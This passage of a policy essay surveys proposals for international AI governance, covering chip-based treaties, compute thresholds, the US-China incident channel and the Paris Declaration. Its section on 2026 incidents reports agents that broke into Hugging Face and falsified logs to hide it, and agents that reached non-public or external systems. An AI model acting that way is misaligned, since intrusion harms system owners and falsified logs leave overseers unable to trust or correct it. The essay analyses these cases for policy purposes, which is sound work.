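*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, borrows from FATF and from the civil aviation and shipping organisations. Its proposed body would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country's regulator enforces minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse goods that uncertified countries had made with the help of AI, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The ban on goods would be very hard to apply, because a customs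 officer can't tell whether an engineer used AI to design a pump. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would promote research and share benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy, and check that countries supervise their developers. Governments would require risk assessments before large training runs, security against theft, audits of data centres, and independent tests before release. The Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the NPT, would allow exports of the best chips only to countries that pass the agency's checks. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last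 phase.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Development above a compute threshold could continue under audit, but a network of government AI institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The American nuclear regulator used a similar power when it closed Peach Bottom. A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, since it expects no pause. The difficulty would come later, when the institutes had to agree that the risk had become unacceptable and a company stood to lose a model that had cost it billions.

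"Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe, takes its name and its bargain from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953. Hatz lists three commitments for members: to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

Other proposals would stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-class chips. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would let one international institution develop advanced AI and forbid everyone else to do so. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal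 plan, MAGIC would require the leading country to hand over its lead before it knew that nobody else was continuing in secret.

### Who would pay, and who could make them

Several of these designs rely on the threat to withhold chips. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have most of the control over chip supply, so the number of members matters less than in the earlier tipping example. These four could heavily penalise countries outside a treaty without help from other members, whereas a treaty with 50 members but none of the four could impose almost no penalty. The penalty would fall mainly on countries that want data centres but can't make chips, such as India and the Gulf states, and they would probably comply.

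Threatening China with further chip restrictions achieves little because, like Iran under banking sanctions, it already bears much of the penalty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The offer of better chips might still attract China, but Trump wants to sell it only older ones and said he would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

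Chips are even less useful for pressuring the United States. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in theory cut off American companies, but Taiwan depends on American arms and both countries would lose their best customers. The European market is a more plausible source of pressure. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept common safety principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. American developers shut out of Europe would lose revenue, but European firms would lose the models they use, and Washington could retaliate.

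The countries with the most chips, and the companies that own them, would bear the cost of side payments, which could be large. At about $30,000 each, the 29,000 chips needed for a 10²⁶ training run would cost some $870 million, nearly as much as the record three-year budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The payment would also be made in chips, which the treaty is meant to control. Canada had the same problem with the reactor it supplied to India. Access to models over the internet would be safer to give away, because the supplier can switch it off, but the recipients would like it less for the same reason. Money can't buy restraint from the United States or China, since both have plenty. The United States may also not want to share chips at all. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

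Peer review costs much less, since regulators would supply the staff and companies would spend time answering questions. Grading countries fairly would be harder. The US federal process for checking models is voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, although California has binding duties. China has binding national rules on generative AI services and on labelling their output, as World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes. If reviewers compared only the laws, China might therefore get the better grade, even though labelling output does little to stop a model from escaping control. Grading effectiveness would be fairer but would require access that neither government has offered. A bad grade might also change nothing, as with FATF's verdict on anonymous American companies.

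Proposals differ on which way compute thresholds should move when they are revised. Belfield expects them to rise, so that they always cover only the few largest systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower them as training becomes more efficient. The choice depends on whether a treaty is meant to monitor the newest models or to keep a given capability out of reach. The second aim requires falling thresholds, which would bring smaller developers under the rules each year. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be hard to adopt, because the United States and China would each want a veto over limits on their own companies. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically unless members voted to stop it, much as UN sanctions on Iran were to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Either country could still leave the treaty.

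Emergency powers over AI already exist at the national level. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models after a report that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A government can stop a model quickly if it has authority over the company. Much of the harm fell on foreign users, who had no say. An international body with the same power would need Washington or Beijing to carry out its orders, and either could refuse. Governments would find it easier to agree on shared criteria for such orders and a duty to explain them to one another.

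### What exists in December 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

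Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. One expert suggested, as an example, an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

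Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 19 November the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, KJZZ reports. None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

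An older safety arrangement between the two countries suggests that the AI channel might be suspended during a political dispute. Their armed forces have held talks since 1998 on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. China broke off the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. If the AI channel closed during a crisis over Taiwan, the two sides would lose it when they were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

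US companies have made promises that nobody can enforce. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

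The Paris Declaration of 9 November is more detailed. Its text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits developers to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and a common framework for evaluating models. But developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. Nine governments signed, including Britain, France and Japan, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Macron later gave higher totals of 18 government leaders and 11 AI company leaders.

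The UN has a scientific panel on AI, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due to meet in May 2027. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it. China favours the UN as the centre of any system and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference report, led by researchers at institutions in Beijing and Cambridge, also criticises export controls as harmful to cooperation. In November the United States instead joined eight partners in an effort to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*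 (2026). The accord brings together some of the governments that could enforce a chip agreement, but its purpose makes China less likely to join one.

An international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, works on common methods for testing models. China is not a member. The European Union is the only body on this list with real legal power over foreign developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models and order changes. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine their developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. It can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training one in the United States.

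Each of these arrangements resembles an early or partial stage of an older regime.

| In December 2026 | Closest earlier stage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | First limits on missiles after nine years |
| White House accord | Responsible Care in the chemical industry, 1988 | Members cut emissions no faster than other companies |
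| Pledges to admit evaluators | Voluntary reviews of nuclear plants by WANO, from 1989 | Regular reviews of every plant, agreed after Fukushima |
| Paris Declaration | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Limits on CFCs agreed after two and a half years |
| UN scientific panel | UN committee on ozone science, 1977 | First ozone treaty after eight years |
| Network of AI institutes | First meeting of the Basel Committee, 1975 | Common capital standard after 13 years |
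| EU powers over AI models | EU list of banned airlines, from 2006 | Some regulators improved, others stayed on the list for decades |

The table makes the AI arrangements look better than they should, because it omits early efforts that never developed further. The Paris Declaration also lacks the US support that the Vienna Convention had.

### Have the 2026 incidents been a founding shock?

VOA reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found it had not seen sensitive personal data. Anthropic's systems also reached external computers during tests. The UN panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest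 real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update.

Diplomacy sped up after the incidents. The United States and China had no channel for such incidents before the summer, and by the end of November there had been summits in Paris and Barbados. On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global agreement, and Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The incidents were not the only cause, since AI executives were also issuing warnings and there had been a series of technology outages.

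The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that the incidents are unlikely to create lasting pressure, because they were remote from most people's lives and did no widespread damage. The amount of damage may matter less than this suggests. The Three Mile Island accident did little physical harm outside the plant, yet American nuclear companies founded INPO because each feared that another company's accident would hurt its own business. No AI company has had comparable reason to fear that a rival's accident would shut it down.

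A shock can also work by changing what leaders believe about the danger. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the race between the United States and China first to a prisoners' dilemma and then to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose that getting ahead is worth 10 to either country, falling behind is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100 to each. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is half as high if only one country races as it is if both do.

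| Chance of disaster if both race | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race: −10. Slow down: −15 | Race: 5. Slow down: 0 |
| 30% | Race: −30. Slow down: −25 | Race: −5. Slow down: 0 |

At 10 percent, the race is a prisoners' dilemma, since each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. That changes at 20 percent, and at 30 percent each does better by slowing down, even if the other races. The race becomes a game of chicken if a country racing alone could be so much more careful that the chance of disaster fell to a tenth. At 30 percent, each country would then slow down if its rival raced, but race if its rival slowed down.

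Leaders convinced that the risk is high might therefore hold back without a treaty. Trump's position has moved a little in this direction. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and in November he said that super intelligence "may be too super". But his government tightened the chip limits three days before he met Xi, and Bessent says the competition will continue.

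So far the incidents have had much the same effect as the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, which within months led to a committee of bank supervisors but no common rules on capital. Like the ozone hole, the incidents gave no country an advantage, which should make agreement easier. But an agent that can break into Hugging Face by accident could also be used to break into a rival's networks, which gives military planners a reason to want more capable agents.
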